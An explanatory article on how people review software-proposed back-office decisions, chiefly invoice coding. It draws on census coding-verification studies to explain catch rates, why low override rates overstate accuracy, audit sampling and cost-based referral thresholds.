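# Human review of automated back-office decisions, and how reviewers' feedback improves and audits the machine

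## What back-office review is and what reviewers' feedback is for

In back-office review, a person checks decisions that software proposes in an organisation's routine paperwork. The back office processes invoices, claims, records, orders and applications, mostly out of customers' sight. Software reads a document or a row of data and produces a recommendation, such as an account code, a sum to pay or a reply to a customer. A reviewer then approves the recommendation or overrides it by rejecting or changing it.

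People checked back-office decisions before software was involved. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how federal agencies traditionally paid a bill. An official authorised the purchase, staff received and accepted the goods, and the invoice arrived. Clerks then compared the order, the receiving report and the invoice for descriptions, quantities, quality and unit prices. Someone in the unit that had ordered or received the goods confirmed that they had arrived and met the specification. A certifying officer then authorised the payment, and in some circumstances could be personally liable for it. The agency kept the documents in case an auditor needed them.

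### One invoice, from arrival to payment

*More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), an essay on invoice coding, describes a real-estate management company with 100,000 invoices a year, hundreds of vendors and dozens of properties. Suppose a plumber sends this company a bill. Text-recognition software can usually read the printed date, name and total. But the bill lacks most of what the company's accounts need: the company's codes for the vendor and for the building where the plumber worked, and the general ledger account, which is the category in the company's books (such as repairs) that the cost is charged to. The plumber has never seen these codes, so software has to infer them from the wording of the bill, the way clerks coded earlier bills, and the company's rules.

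Earlier bills are an unreliable guide because different clerks code similar invoices differently, and the finished record rarely shows why. In the essay's example, a bill lists tea, cookies and plates at ten dollars each, and the clerk has put twenty dollars in one account and ten in another. The clerk may have grouped the tea and cookies as food, but the record doesn't rule out another grouping.

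The clerk then sees the software's proposals on a screen. Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, describe an invoice system that shows the document next to the extracted values and highlights fields with a low confidence score, which is the software's estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right. Documents that score below a set threshold go to a person. The clerk accepts or corrects each value. For every correction, the system stores the original value, the corrected value, the field name, the document type and the supplier category. Reviewing a flagged document takes about 45 seconds on average, compared with about 120 to process the same invoice entirely by hand.

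Commercial products work in much the same way. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes software that watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts their contents, looks up the vendor and prompts a person for help if it cannot find one. The software can create a record for a new vendor, but the record stays blocked until a member of staff unblocks it, often after telephoning the vendor's finance department. The software then suggests an account for each line of the invoice and leaves a draft, with a note giving its reasons for the fields that need review. A person can confirm or change the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. According to the overview, this review depends on the settings and on the software's confidence, but Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that a person must approve every draft before it is posted to the books.

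Payment comes after that, and the clerk's approval of the codes does not establish that the company owes the money. For example, the Payables Agent does not match invoices to purchase orders, a central part of the older examination, so a person or another program still has to do it.

### Other work of the same shape

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) puts insurance claims in the same category as matching supplier invoices to orders. (COSO is a group of five American accounting and auditing associations whose internal control framework many companies use.) Software recommends paying, reducing or refusing a claim, and a claims handler decides. A lender's software scores a credit application, and an underwriter accepts or overturns the result.

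Alerts for fraud and money laundering fit the pattern, since each alert is a recommendation that an analyst either pursues or closes. This leaves a large gap, because analysts never see suspicious payments that raise no alert, however careful their review. Stock ordering differs in when the outcome is known. Software proposes a quantity and a planner raises or lowers it, but nobody knows which quantity was more accurate until the goods have sold or failed to sell.

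The literature uses "agent" sometimes for the software and sometimes for the person working with it. Microsoft's pages call the software the "agent" and the person who checks it the "agent supervisor". Oracle's *Keep a Human in the Loop* likewise describes AI agents that must get an employee's approval, for example before creating a purchase order above a certain amount. But in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers customer support at Airbnb, the agent is the human support worker, who compares two replies drafted by a language model while serving a customer. From here on, "reviewer" means the person, and "AI agent" means software built on a language model that carries out several steps of a task by itself. "Agent" alone appears only in titles, product names and quotations.

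### Three uses for one response

When a clerk changes the machine's code for a plumber's bill from "utilities" to "repairs", the correction keeps a wrong entry out of the books. The corrected code can also be used to train the system, as a training label, which is the answer attached to a case that a model learns from. An auditor may also use the correction as evidence of how often the machine is wrong and whether anyone is really checking it.

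Corrections are unusually useful for teaching a system. *Learning from Accountants* (2026) points out that a correction marks the first answer as wrong and supplies a better one, with no extra work for the clerk. Its author, who also wrote the essay on invoice coding, works with PredictAP, a vendor of such software, which is a reason for caution about the essay's enthusiasm for feedback. The essay also lists weaker signals that clerks give during their normal work, such as a long pause over one field, which may indicate doubt. Asking the clerk why a prediction was wrong yields more information, but it takes time, and free-text answers are hard for a system to learn from.

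One click often does not do all three jobs. Sage Intacct's *Best practices to train AI for smarter automation*, a help page for an accounting product, says that the software learns only from bills that users post or submit for approval. A clerk who spots a wrong prediction, deletes the transaction and starts again stops the error as surely as one who corrects it in place, but the software learns nothing from the deletion.

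The thumbs-down button in Microsoft's product has nearly the opposite defect. It sends Microsoft the dislike, the user's reason if given, and the feature concerned, but it doesn't automatically send the invoice data or the suggestion. Clicking it also doesn't correct the account on the invoice line. According to Microsoft, later suggestions are instead shaped by the customer's own history of invoices and accounting decisions, so a wrong code that the reviewer misses can be used in making the next suggestion.

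Approvals are harder to interpret than corrections, because the log records the same approval whether a clerk worked out the right code and agreed with the machine or clicked without looking. A clerk who clicks without looking may do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking for the person's answer before showing the machine's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts responses by whether the person's initial decision was right, whether the machine's advice was right, and whether the person then switched. An ordinary office log doesn't include the clerk's initial decision, so its entries can't be sorted this way.

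Review is dependent when the reviewer sees the machine's proposed answer while deciding, and independent when the reviewer decides the case without seeing that answer and then compares the two. Both kinds could use the same approve button. COSO makes roughly this distinction for auditors. If software matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the posting from the software's output alone, the company is relying on the AI. It then needs evidence about the AI itself, including the prompt, configuration and model version, and a clear rationale for any sampling. If a responsible employee instead redoes the match, on all items or a sample, and documents the work, the company has a separate human check and may need less evidence about the software.

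Auditors can measure the machine's errors by drawing cases at random and deciding them afresh. This is more accurate than counting overrides, because that count leaves out errors the reviewers missed and includes correct decisions they wrongly changed. GAO dates statistical sampling of invoices in the US government to the 1960s, when agencies adopted it to avoid examining every small bill. Examiners can use a random sample to estimate the quality of all the invoices it was drawn from. An agency that samples accepts some undetected overpayments, and GAO requires that the cost of examining the sample plus the projected losses be less than the cost of examining every invoice.

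The written reason for an override also matters mainly after the event. COSO recommends attaching it to the transaction record. A busy clerk has an incentive to skip it because it doesn't help correct the current invoice, but without it an auditor may be unable to tell a deliberate change from a mistake.

### The four outcomes of a review

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer approves it or changes it. That gives four possible outcomes.

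| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves it** | Right recommendation approved | Missed error |
| **Reviewer changes it** | False correction | Error put right |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers put right:

catch rate = errors put right ÷ all wrong recommendations

The catch rate uses only the right-hand column. A reviewer who changed every decision might score well on it while wrongly changing every correct decision in the left-hand column, so false corrections need their own count.

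Researchers have other names for the same cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure these outcomes, calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses over-reliance more narrowly, for people who gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. Rates of over-reliance from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

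*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the cells need separate counts. In its experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, none of them professional dealers or appraisers, judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from a language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was wrong on a quarter of them. Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time, compared with 35.4% for those who also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. Yet the second group made the correct final decision more often, 66.9% of the time against 61.8%.

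People with the fuller display followed the advice more often. Because the advice was right three times in four, they lost a little on the wrong recommendations and gained more on the right ones. It is less certain how far the display itself lowered the catch rate. A test across all four versions of the display found no detectable difference on the listings with wrong advice, but a pooled comparison found that showing the separate verdicts reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Either way, a manager watching only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement.

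The car task had only two possible answers, so anyone who overrode wrong advice necessarily chose the right one. An invoice clerk chooses from a long list of ledger accounts and can replace one wrong code with another. Such a change is an override but does not correct the error, so it lowers the catch rate just as a missed error does. In the tea and cookies case, the company may have no settled rule, and two competent clerks would disagree about what counts as wrong. An auditor has to establish the right answer before filling in any cell of the table.

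### A running example: 10,000 invoices

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and software proposes a vendor, a property and a ledger account for each one. The software gets all three right on 9,400 invoices and at least one wrong on the other 600, but nobody at the company knows in advance which 600.

An error rate of 6% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Gosmar and Zenezini tested their system on 100 documents, five from each of 20 combinations of supplier and document type. It got every required field right on 92.5% of documents without human correction, and on 98.5% with it. The test was small and weighted rare and common kinds of document equally. Much of the task also seems to have been reading what the documents state, which is easier than inferring a ledger account, so another company's software could easily do worse.

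For simplicity, suppose that each of the 600 invoices has one right coding, and that a clerk who changes a wrong recommendation always changes it to the right coding. The number of wrongly coded invoices left after review is then the number of missed errors among the 600 plus the number of false corrections among the 9,400.

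## How many errors a checking clerk catches, 1960s to 1980s

The number of those 600 wrong invoices that get past review depends on how well people check work that somebody else has already done. Statistical offices were measuring this in the 1960s, on work very like invoice coding. People describe their occupation in a few words on a census form, and a clerk turns the words into a number from a long official list, which statisticians call coding. According to *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986), coding took more than 300 person-years in the 1970 Swedish census, and Statistics Sweden hired around 300 temporary clerks for each census to do it.

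A clerk codes what is on the form, whether or not it is true. In Lyberg's example, a dentist gives "brain surgeon" as an occupation. A clerk who enters the number for brain surgeon has coded correctly, and the false answer is a separate problem. The same applies to an invoice clerk who correctly codes a bill from a plumber who overcharged.

Even by this forgiving standard, error rates between 10% and 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry. Many of the errors cancel out in national totals, but not when someone uses the individual records. An early Swedish study of the labour force survey found that only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest were coding errors. Lyberg wanted tighter control in administrative systems than in statistics, because a single wrong code in an administrative system can affect the person it concerns.

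### Checking with the first code in view

The usual safeguard was a second clerk. Clerk A wrote a code on the form, and clerk B read the answer and the code together and changed the code only if it seemed wrong. Statisticians call this dependent verification. It is dependent review with clerk A in the machine's place.

Statistics Sweden had taken the method more or less for granted, and nobody proposed an alternative when the office planned the 1965 census. Then evaluation results from the US Census Bureau reached Stockholm and raised doubts. In 1967 the office drew a sample of forms that had already been through checking and gave them to three especially skilled coders, who worked without seeing one another's codes. Where at least two of the three agreed, their code became the standard. The evaluators then compared that standard with clerk A's original code and with the code left after clerk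 B's check. Lyberg gives the counts for one of the four subsamples:

| | Relationship to head of household (one digit) | Industry (three digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a majority code | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before checking | 19 | 80 |
| Wrong after checking | 9 | 53 |
| Share of errors removed | 53% | 34% |

Checking removed about half the errors on a question that clerks rarely miscoded, but only a third on the question they miscoded 14.6% of the time. It added more than 20% to the cost of the original coding.

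The 34% is probably a little unfair to the checkers. The three skilled coders disagreed with each other on 14% of the industry cases. When they split two to one, the evaluation counted a clerk who agreed with the minority as wrong. Lyberg calls this procedure dubious and says it probably exaggerates how ineffective the checking was. Lyberg also denies that the money was wasted, arguing that clerks work better when they know a control programme exists. That may be true, but the report contains no measurement of it.

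American results were similar or worse. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris, 1984) describes practice at the National Center for Health Statistics, the US agency that codes causes of death from death certificates. Studies there and at the Census Bureau had found that dependent checkers tended to agree with the first clerk. In some cases they accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, a catch rate of only 30%. They almost never changed a right code to a wrong one.

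Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that a dependent checker would miss half of all wrong codes. Experiments reported in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) support that figure fairly well, as control coders missed at least 50% of errors. The same researchers also tested field workers who updated an existing list of housing units on the street, and these workers added only 81% of the missing units. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* likewise reports that people working from a list tended not to add missing homes or delete ones that didn't belong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory behind this work to AI suggestions.

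Even so, dependent review is quick and cheap, and it disrupts the work very little. Harris adds that it does better than independent review on items that need no judgement, such as a person's sex, age or place of birth, where the checker only has to see whether the entry matches the form. Most invoices contain some fields like these and some that need judgement. A clerk can reasonably check the date and the total with the software's reading in view, but the ledger account is more like the industry code, where Swedish checkers left two in three errors uncorrected.

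### Putting the best clerks first

Offices normally had ordinary clerks do the first coding and their best people check it. Lyberg argued for the reverse. Suppose half the staff code with a 20% error rate and the other half with 10%, and that any checker finds half of the errors.

- Weaker clerks code, stronger clerks check: 20% × 0.5 = 10% of codes still wrong.
- Stronger clerks code, weaker clerks check: 10% × 0.5 = 5% of codes still wrong.

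The argument depends on both groups catching about the same share of errors, though one would expect better coders to be better checkers. Lyberg supports the assumption by noting that the catch rate was rather stable in the evaluation studies. The rates also don't have to be equal. If the weaker clerks caught 50% of errors, the stronger ones would have to catch 75% for the usual arrangement to do equally well, and none of the figures above for checking codes is close to that. Planners suggested the reversed order for both the 1965 and 1970 Swedish censuses, but Lyberg reports "psychological resistance" to it among managers.

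When software does the first coding, the same arithmetic can help decide where to spend money. In the invoice example, halving the software's errors from 600 to 300 leaves 150 wrong after a check that catches 50% of them. Raising the catch rate to 75% without changing the software also leaves 150. Nothing in the census record suggests that such an increase in the catch rate is easy to achieve.

Neither coders nor checkers can fix some errors. When Statistics Sweden traced the causes of wrong industry codes in its labour force survey, about 24% were wholly the coder's fault, and most came from the code list or the aids for using it. For the 1975 census, the office merged categories that people's answers weren't detailed enough to tell apart, such as chemists and physicists. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% in 1970 to almost 8%, though the clerks also had fewer questions to code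 in 1975. A company whose clerks can't agree whether paper plates belong under food or supplies may reduce errors more by merging the two accounts than by adding another reviewer.

### Checking without the first code in view

Independent review, which statisticians call independent verification, took some effort on paper because the second clerk had to work without seeing the first clerk's codes. The office could mask those codes, copy the forms, or have each clerk write codes on a separate sheet, which Lyberg thought was the best of the three. A computer could then compare the clerks' codes.

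The comparison needs a rule for deciding which code to keep. The 1960 US census used a three-way scheme, in which three clerks coded each case and the code chosen by at least two of them stood. If all three differed, the case got special treatment. This wasted effort, because once two clerks agreed, the third couldn't change the result. The American and Swedish censuses of 1970 therefore used a two-way scheme, in which two clerks coded each case and a third coded it only if they disagreed.

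Harris shows how much this saves. In a study of cause-of-death coding, all three coders agreed on 90.3% of cases and split two to one on about 9%. With only two coders, the unanimous cases would still be agreements, and so would a third of the split cases, since the dissenter is equally likely to be any of the three. Two coders would therefore settle 93.3% of cases, and the other 6.7% would need a third coder.

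The same study found that the majority code was correct about 97% of the time overall. It was correct 98.5% of the time when all three coders agreed, but slightly less than 80% of the time when only two did. Anyone using majority codes as the truth should therefore send the split cases to an expert.

Lyberg retells an earlier example from Harris of how a majority can be wrong. Under the coding rules for deaths, a clerk enters 111 whenever diagnosis X appears. A later rule requires anyone who has entered 111 to look for diagnosis Y and, if it is there, change the code to 123. Two careless clerks stop at 111, so the careful clerk who arrives at 123 is outvoted and charged with an error. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders make good ones look worse in this way and rejected the idea. Lyberg still thought it must happen now and then, because new instructions keep arriving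 during a census and conscientious clerks learn them first. A company that changes its rules for booking repairs halfway through the year runs the same risk.

In the Swedish evaluations, coders who received the same forms again after about three weeks often coded them differently. The experts who supplied the "true" codes for 1970 also varied considerably in their coding. Lyberg concluded that complex coding has no experts in the sense of people who are always right.

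Independent review also costs more and takes longer, so Statistics Sweden didn't use it throughout the 1970 census. It tends to detect a decline in a clerk's work late, after the matching. Still, by 1986 independent review had more or less replaced dependent review at the office.

### Passing or rejecting a whole batch

Checking every case twice was too expensive for routine work, so offices borrowed acceptance sampling from factories. An inspector examines a random sample from a batch and passes the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of errors. At the National Center for Health Statistics, a batch was about 2,500 to 3,000 death records, all coded by one clerk. If the sample had too many errors, the office had the entire batch coded again.

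One plan that Harris describes takes 90 records and passes the batch if at most 7 are wrong. Whether a given batch passes is partly luck, and the operating characteristic curve shows how much. It plots the probability of passing against the batch's true error rate. If *p* is the share of records that the inspector would mark as wrong, the probability of passing is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ C(90, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(90 − k), for k = 0 to 7

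where C(90, k) is the number of ways to choose k records out of 90. An inspector who finds every error makes *p* equal to the true error rate. An inspector who misses half of them makes *p* half the true rate, so the batch looks twice as good as it is. Harris gives all the figures in the middle column below and the 70.6% in the last one. The other three follow from the formula.

| True error rate of the batch | Passes if the inspector misses no errors | Passes if the inspector misses half |
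|---|---|---|
| 4% | 97% | over 99% |
| 6% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 92% |
| 14% | 5.3% | 70.6% |

The choice of inspector hardly matters when batches have few errors. But at a 14% error rate, under the same sampling plan, a careful inspector sends back almost every batch, while one who catches 50% of errors, as in Lyberg's rule of thumb, accepts seven in ten. This difference is a strong reason to have inspectors code the sample independently, as the Center's did.

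The Center had previously sampled 900 death records per batch and allowed up to 45 errors. Under that plan, a batch with 6% errors passed 11% of the time, compared with 83% with the sample of 90. The Center accepted the weaker protection because its coders' average error rate had stayed at or below 3% from 1980 to 1982. The smaller samples, together with two-way checking, also cut the resources used to measure medical coding by 75%. Harris concedes that the smaller sample would be slower to show a real decline in quality.

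The Center also tried to reduce inspection by having inspectors check records in order and stop once the verdict on the batch was clear. In theory, this cut the inspection of one batch of hospital records from 500 codings to 61. But coding errors are not spread evenly through a batch, so the first records can mislead, and records after the stopping point had no chance of being checked. An accounts manager who looks closely at only the first twenty invoices every Monday has the same problem. The Center's staff fixed it by drawing several small samples from across the whole batch.

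### Why a low override rate is not high accuracy

In the earlier example, the software codes 600 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices wrongly. Suppose the clerks see the software's answer when they review each recommendation, catch half of the errors, and never change a correct answer. They override 300 recommendations and approve the other 9,700, so the logged override rate is 3%. A manager who treats every approval as proof that the software was right will report 97% accuracy, when the actual figure is 94%.

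The gap widens as review gets worse. At the 30% catch rate implied by Harris's worst cases, clerks would override only 180 invoices and the software would seem 98.2% accurate, while 420 wrong codes went into the books. If the clerks' catch rate fell from the first level to this one over a busy year, the manager's chart would show the software steadily improving, although the software had not changed.

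False corrections push the other way. The full relation is:

override rate = (catch rate × error rate) + (false-correction rate × (1 − error rate))

Here the false-correction rate is the share of right recommendations that reviewers change. With a 50% catch rate, clerks would have to change about 3.2% of the 9,400 right answers, or 300 invoices, for the override rate to equal the true error rate of 6%, and the match would be a coincidence. If they changed more than that, the override rate would make the software look worse than it is. This is less likely when reviewers can see the software's answer, given the American finding that checkers almost never change a right code. In such reviews, the override rate will therefore usually overstate accuracy.

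### Deciding 500 invoices afresh

To remedy this, the company draws an audit sample of 500 invoices at random from all 10,000, including those that clerks approved unchanged. A competent coder codes the original documents without seeing the software's recommendation or the first clerk's decision. The auditor then compares these codes with the ones the software proposed.

About 30 of the 500 should differ, which is 6%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion is

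1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points either way. The estimate therefore runs from roughly 3.9% to 8.1%, which is wide but still enough to rule out the 3% in the override log. Halving the margin would take four times as many invoices.

At Gosmar and Zenezini's figure of 120 seconds for a document processed by hand, blind coding of a 500-document sample takes under 17 hours. Coding all 10,000 documents that way would take about 333 hours and defeat the purpose of having the software. Dependent review of all 10,000, at 45 seconds each, would take 125 hours. It is therefore sensible to use dependent review for the daily work and blind coding for the sample.

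Letting the audit coder see the software's answer could save more, but it can also inflate the software's measured accuracy. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Online workers labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination, with five people to each excerpt and a majority vote deciding each label. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model and others did not. The researchers graded the model against the majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and omitted labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed its suggestions. These were crowdworkers choosing among themes with several defensible answers, so the inflation should be smaller for a ledger account with a clear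 rule. But taking the majority of five reviewers did not prevent it, because all five had seen the same suggestion.

The suggestions didn't save time in that experiment either. Workers who saw them took longer per excerpt, though part of the difference may come from an extra question they answered about how helpful the suggestions were.

A blind coder makes mistakes too, and each one looks like an error by the software. If the audit coder gets 3% of the straightforward invoices wrong, the measured error rate rises from 6% to nearly 9%. *Coding of survey responses* (Svensson, 2011) describes how Statistics Sweden's later routine deals with this. A second person independently codes at least 5% of the records that clerks have coded in each relevant survey, and the office decides which code is correct whenever the two differ. The second person often codes more than 5%, because the office wants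 an error rate for every individual coder. Automatically coded answers get the same test at least once every three years.

Settling disagreements can't reveal an error that both sides made. This is a particular danger with invoices, because software trained on a company's old bills may have learned the habits of the clerks who now audit it. Svensson also mentions that the office had yet to decide what error rate was unacceptable, a difficulty that statistics doesn't remove.

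### Testing clerks on known answers

The audit sample gives a good estimate of how often the software is wrong but a poor estimate of how many of those errors the clerks catch, because only about 30 of its 500 invoices carry a wrong recommendation. If the clerks had corrected 15 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 50%, give or take 18 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a good team from a poor one, let alone compare individual clerks.

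The census offices could test clerks with what Lyberg calls a "master set", a collection of cases whose correct codes the office has already established. Tore Dalenius and O. Frank set out the idea in 1968. Supervisors can use such a set to decide who is ready for real work and who needs more training, and later to see whether a clerk's performance is slipping. They can also use it to test the code list, since a category that good clerks keep getting wrong is probably badly defined.

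To test a reviewer, the supervisor has to attach a recommendation to each known-answer case and make some of the recommendations wrong. With 200 wrong recommendations mixed into the ordinary queue, the margin of error on a 50% catch rate shrinks to about 7 percentage points. The company can then use the catch rate to estimate the software's true error rate from the override rate. If clerks override 3% of recommendations and catch half of the planted errors, the true error rate is about 3% ÷ 0.5 = 6%, provided that clerks rarely override correct recommendations.

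That calculation holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The Swedish checkers removed 53% of errors on household relationships but only 34% on industry, so a test full of easy mistakes would overstate how many errors clerks catch, and the correction would then understate how often the software is wrong. Census offices also had trouble finding suitable cases. Lyberg thought it most practical to take them from an earlier survey of the same kind, but those cases can't show how well the current process is working. Statistics Sweden built a master set for the 1970 census to prevent errors and found that it worked best as teaching material. New clerks spent two weeks on it before starting on real forms.

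## Machines take the easy cases and refer the rest, from the 1970s

Clerks who check every case spend most of their time on cases that were already correct. In the early 1970s, Statistics Sweden began experimenting with having a computer code the routine answers and clerks code the rest. It first used this method in a regular survey in 1978, to code the goods that households had bought. *On the Use of Automated Coding at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes how the method worked and what it saved.

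### Matching answers against a dictionary

The computer stored a dictionary of descriptions, each with its code. To build it, the office took a sample of answers, usually from an earlier survey, and had its best coders code them. Descriptions that always led to the same code could go into the dictionary, and ambiguous ones generally stayed out. Staff then typed in each new answer and the computer looked for a match. If it found one, it assigned the code, and otherwise the answer went to a clerk.

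The unmatched answers helped to improve the dictionary. In the 1978 survey the computer processed purchases in 33 batches. Staff added a new description once it had appeared in at least three households, provided that it pointed to only one code. The dictionary grew from 1,459 descriptions to 4,230, but most of the additions helped little. The third version coded 67% of purchases, and no later version coded more than 73%, because a few common descriptions cover most of what people buy. Over the whole survey the computer coded 65% of purchases, and fewer than 1% of those codes were wrong.

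A dictionary had to contain the wording people actually use. An official list of about 11,000 occupations matched only 36% to 40% of answers in two experiments, and a dictionary of 1,637 descriptions taken from real answers did better. Wording also changes over time. Some cleaners in the 1970 census called themselves "local keepers", a term that did not exist in 1965, so a dictionary built from 1965 answers could not code them. Such failures are fairly harmless because unmatched answers go to a clerk.

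In the 1980 census, the computer coded 71.5% of occupations. It could resolve some ambiguous job titles because clerks had already coded each person's industry. For example, upholsterers got one occupation code if they worked in construction and another if they worked in any other industry.

The office also tried looser matching, on fragments of words. In one experiment this raised the share of answers coded by computer from 69% to 84%, but lowered the share of those codes that were correct from 92% to 84%. Lyberg therefore tracks both shares and warns against multiplying them together. A machine that codes half the cases with 90% accuracy and one that codes 90% of them with 50% accuracy both score 0.45, but the first puts wrong codes on 5% of all cases and the second on 45%.

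Automation saved much less money than the 71.5% suggests. Clerks first went through the unmatched occupations on a screen, without the census forms, at 217 records an hour. They had to look up the forms for those they still could not code, 11.4% of all records, at 27 records an hour. At those speeds, these records took about three-quarters of the clerks' coding time. Staff also had to type in every job description, including the ones the computer could match. Lyberg estimates the saving at about 10% of the cost of coding occupation and social class, though the office could not have found enough staff to do the work by hand in a reasonable time.

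### Coding workplace injuries by machine

A dictionary either matches an answer or doesn't, but the US Census Bureau also tried methods that weight each combination of word and code and pick the code with the highest total. Gillman and Appel, in *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau*, describe the system the bureau built to code industry and occupation in the 1990 census. Once a system produces scores, an office can set a referral threshold, the confidence score below which a case goes to a person.

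The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses such a threshold to code workplace injuries. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a nurse who strained her lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped. The Bureau assigns six codes to each short account like this one: the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source of the injury and any secondary source. Its software learned to assign these codes from more than a million cases the Bureau had already coded.

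*OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) recounts that the Bureau at first used the software only to review codes that people had assigned. In 2014 the Bureau let it assign 26% of occupation codes and no other types of code. For the 2022 survey, the software coded 92% of all items, according to the Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). Staff then validated those codes.

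The share has since fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives 89% for occupation in the 2023 survey, but only 72% for the nature of the injury and 79% to 84% for the other four codes. Measure warned in 2017 that a new code list could force a return to manual coding until the software had enough cases to learn from. That may have happened here, since the share fell for all five injury codes but rose for occupation.

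Measure also compared the software with people. The Bureau took 1,000 cases from 2011, hid their codes and gave each case to three experts in different regions to code again. National experts settled the disagreements. The table shows how often the original manual process and a neural network trained on other cases agreed with the settled codes.

| Code | Manual process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
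| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source of injury | 62.8% | 75.8% |

The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than manual coding, even though the manual codes had already been through automatic consistency checks and review at state and national level. But pairs of the regional experts agreed only 70.4% of the time on average, so some of the "errors" in both columns are probably reasonable answers to unclear accounts.

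These results complicate the argument for referral, since a clerk may do no better on the cases that are hard for the machine. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes a direct test. For each possible threshold, the Bureau uses the machine's code above it and the human code below it, then compares the mixture with the experts' codes to find the threshold with the best overall quality. The test leaves out the cost of the clerks' time, which a company paying for invoice review has to consider.

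### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose software proposes a coding for an invoice with confidence *c*, where *c* is the true probability that the coding is right. Let *L* be the cost of an error that reaches the books and *r* the cost of a review. Reviewers correct a share *d* of wrong codings (the catch rate) and wrongly change a share *f* of right ones. Each wrong change also costs *L*.

If nobody reviews the invoice, the expected cost is the chance of an error times its price:

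(1 − c) × L

If somebody does, the company pays for the review, for the errors the reviewer misses and for the false corrections:

r + (1 − c) × (1 − d) × L + c × f × L

Review pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

(1 − c) × d × L > r + c × f × L

The left side is the expected value of the errors caught, and the right side is the price of the review plus the damage it does. Solving for *c* gives the referral threshold. The company should refer the invoice when

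c < (d × L − r) ÷ (L × (d + f))

Suppose an error costs $40 to find and fix later, a review costs $1.50, and reviewers never change a right answer. If they catch every error, the threshold is 1 − 1.50 ÷ 40, or 96.25%. If they catch half, it is 1 − 1.50 ÷ 20, or 92.5%.

Such rules go back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. In papers of 1957 and 1970, Chow showed when a machine should decline to name a character, given the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of declining. This is known as the reject option. The 96.25% threshold is Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer standing by, and the catch rate adjusts it for an imperfect one. (Researchers have since built models that learn which cases to hand over.)

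The threshold is sensitive to the other figures as well:

| Assumptions | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| L = $40, r = $1.50, f = 0 | 96.25% | 92.5% |
| As above, but reviewers change 1% of right answers | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| As in the first row, but a review costs $4.50 | 88.75% | 77.5% |
| As in the first row, but an error costs $400 | 99.6% | 99.25% |

A company with worse reviewers should refer fewer invoices, because a review that catches half as many errors is worth half as much but costs the same. If an error costs only $3 and reviewers catch half, no invoice is worth reviewing, however low its score. A single threshold for all invoices is therefore hard to defend when some are for $30 and others for $30,000.

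The third row matters because referred cases tend to be the slow ones. The Swedish clerks coded their hardest records at one-eighth the speed of the easier ones. A company that estimates *r* from its average invoice will probably set the threshold too high.

Independent review needs a different version of the rule. If the clerk's code replaces the machine's, what counts is the clerk's accuracy, *h*, on cases of that kind. Referral then pays when

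h > c + r ÷ L

If a clerk is right 95% of the time and the costs are those in the first row, the threshold is 91.25%. If people are right only about half the time, as with the Bureau's event codes, it would make little sense to have them replace a recommendation that has a 60% chance of being right.

The US Census Bureau instead sets its threshold by the average error rate of the codes it accepts. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model that has coded industry and occupation in a large household survey since late 2025. Accepting codes with a score of at least 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, the most the Bureau allows its clerks. If the scores are accurate, a code that only just passes has an 18% chance of being wrong. For an invoice with that score, a $1.50 review that catches half of $40 errors would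 prevent an average of $3.60 in losses, so a threshold based on the average error rate can leave many worthwhile reviews undone.

### What a confidence score means

The referral rule works only if a score of 95% means a 95% chance of being right. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 950 of every 1,000 recommendations scored at 95% are right. An auditor can test this by grouping audited cases by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its recommendations that were right. Measure reports that the injury software's predicted probabilities were close to the true ones.

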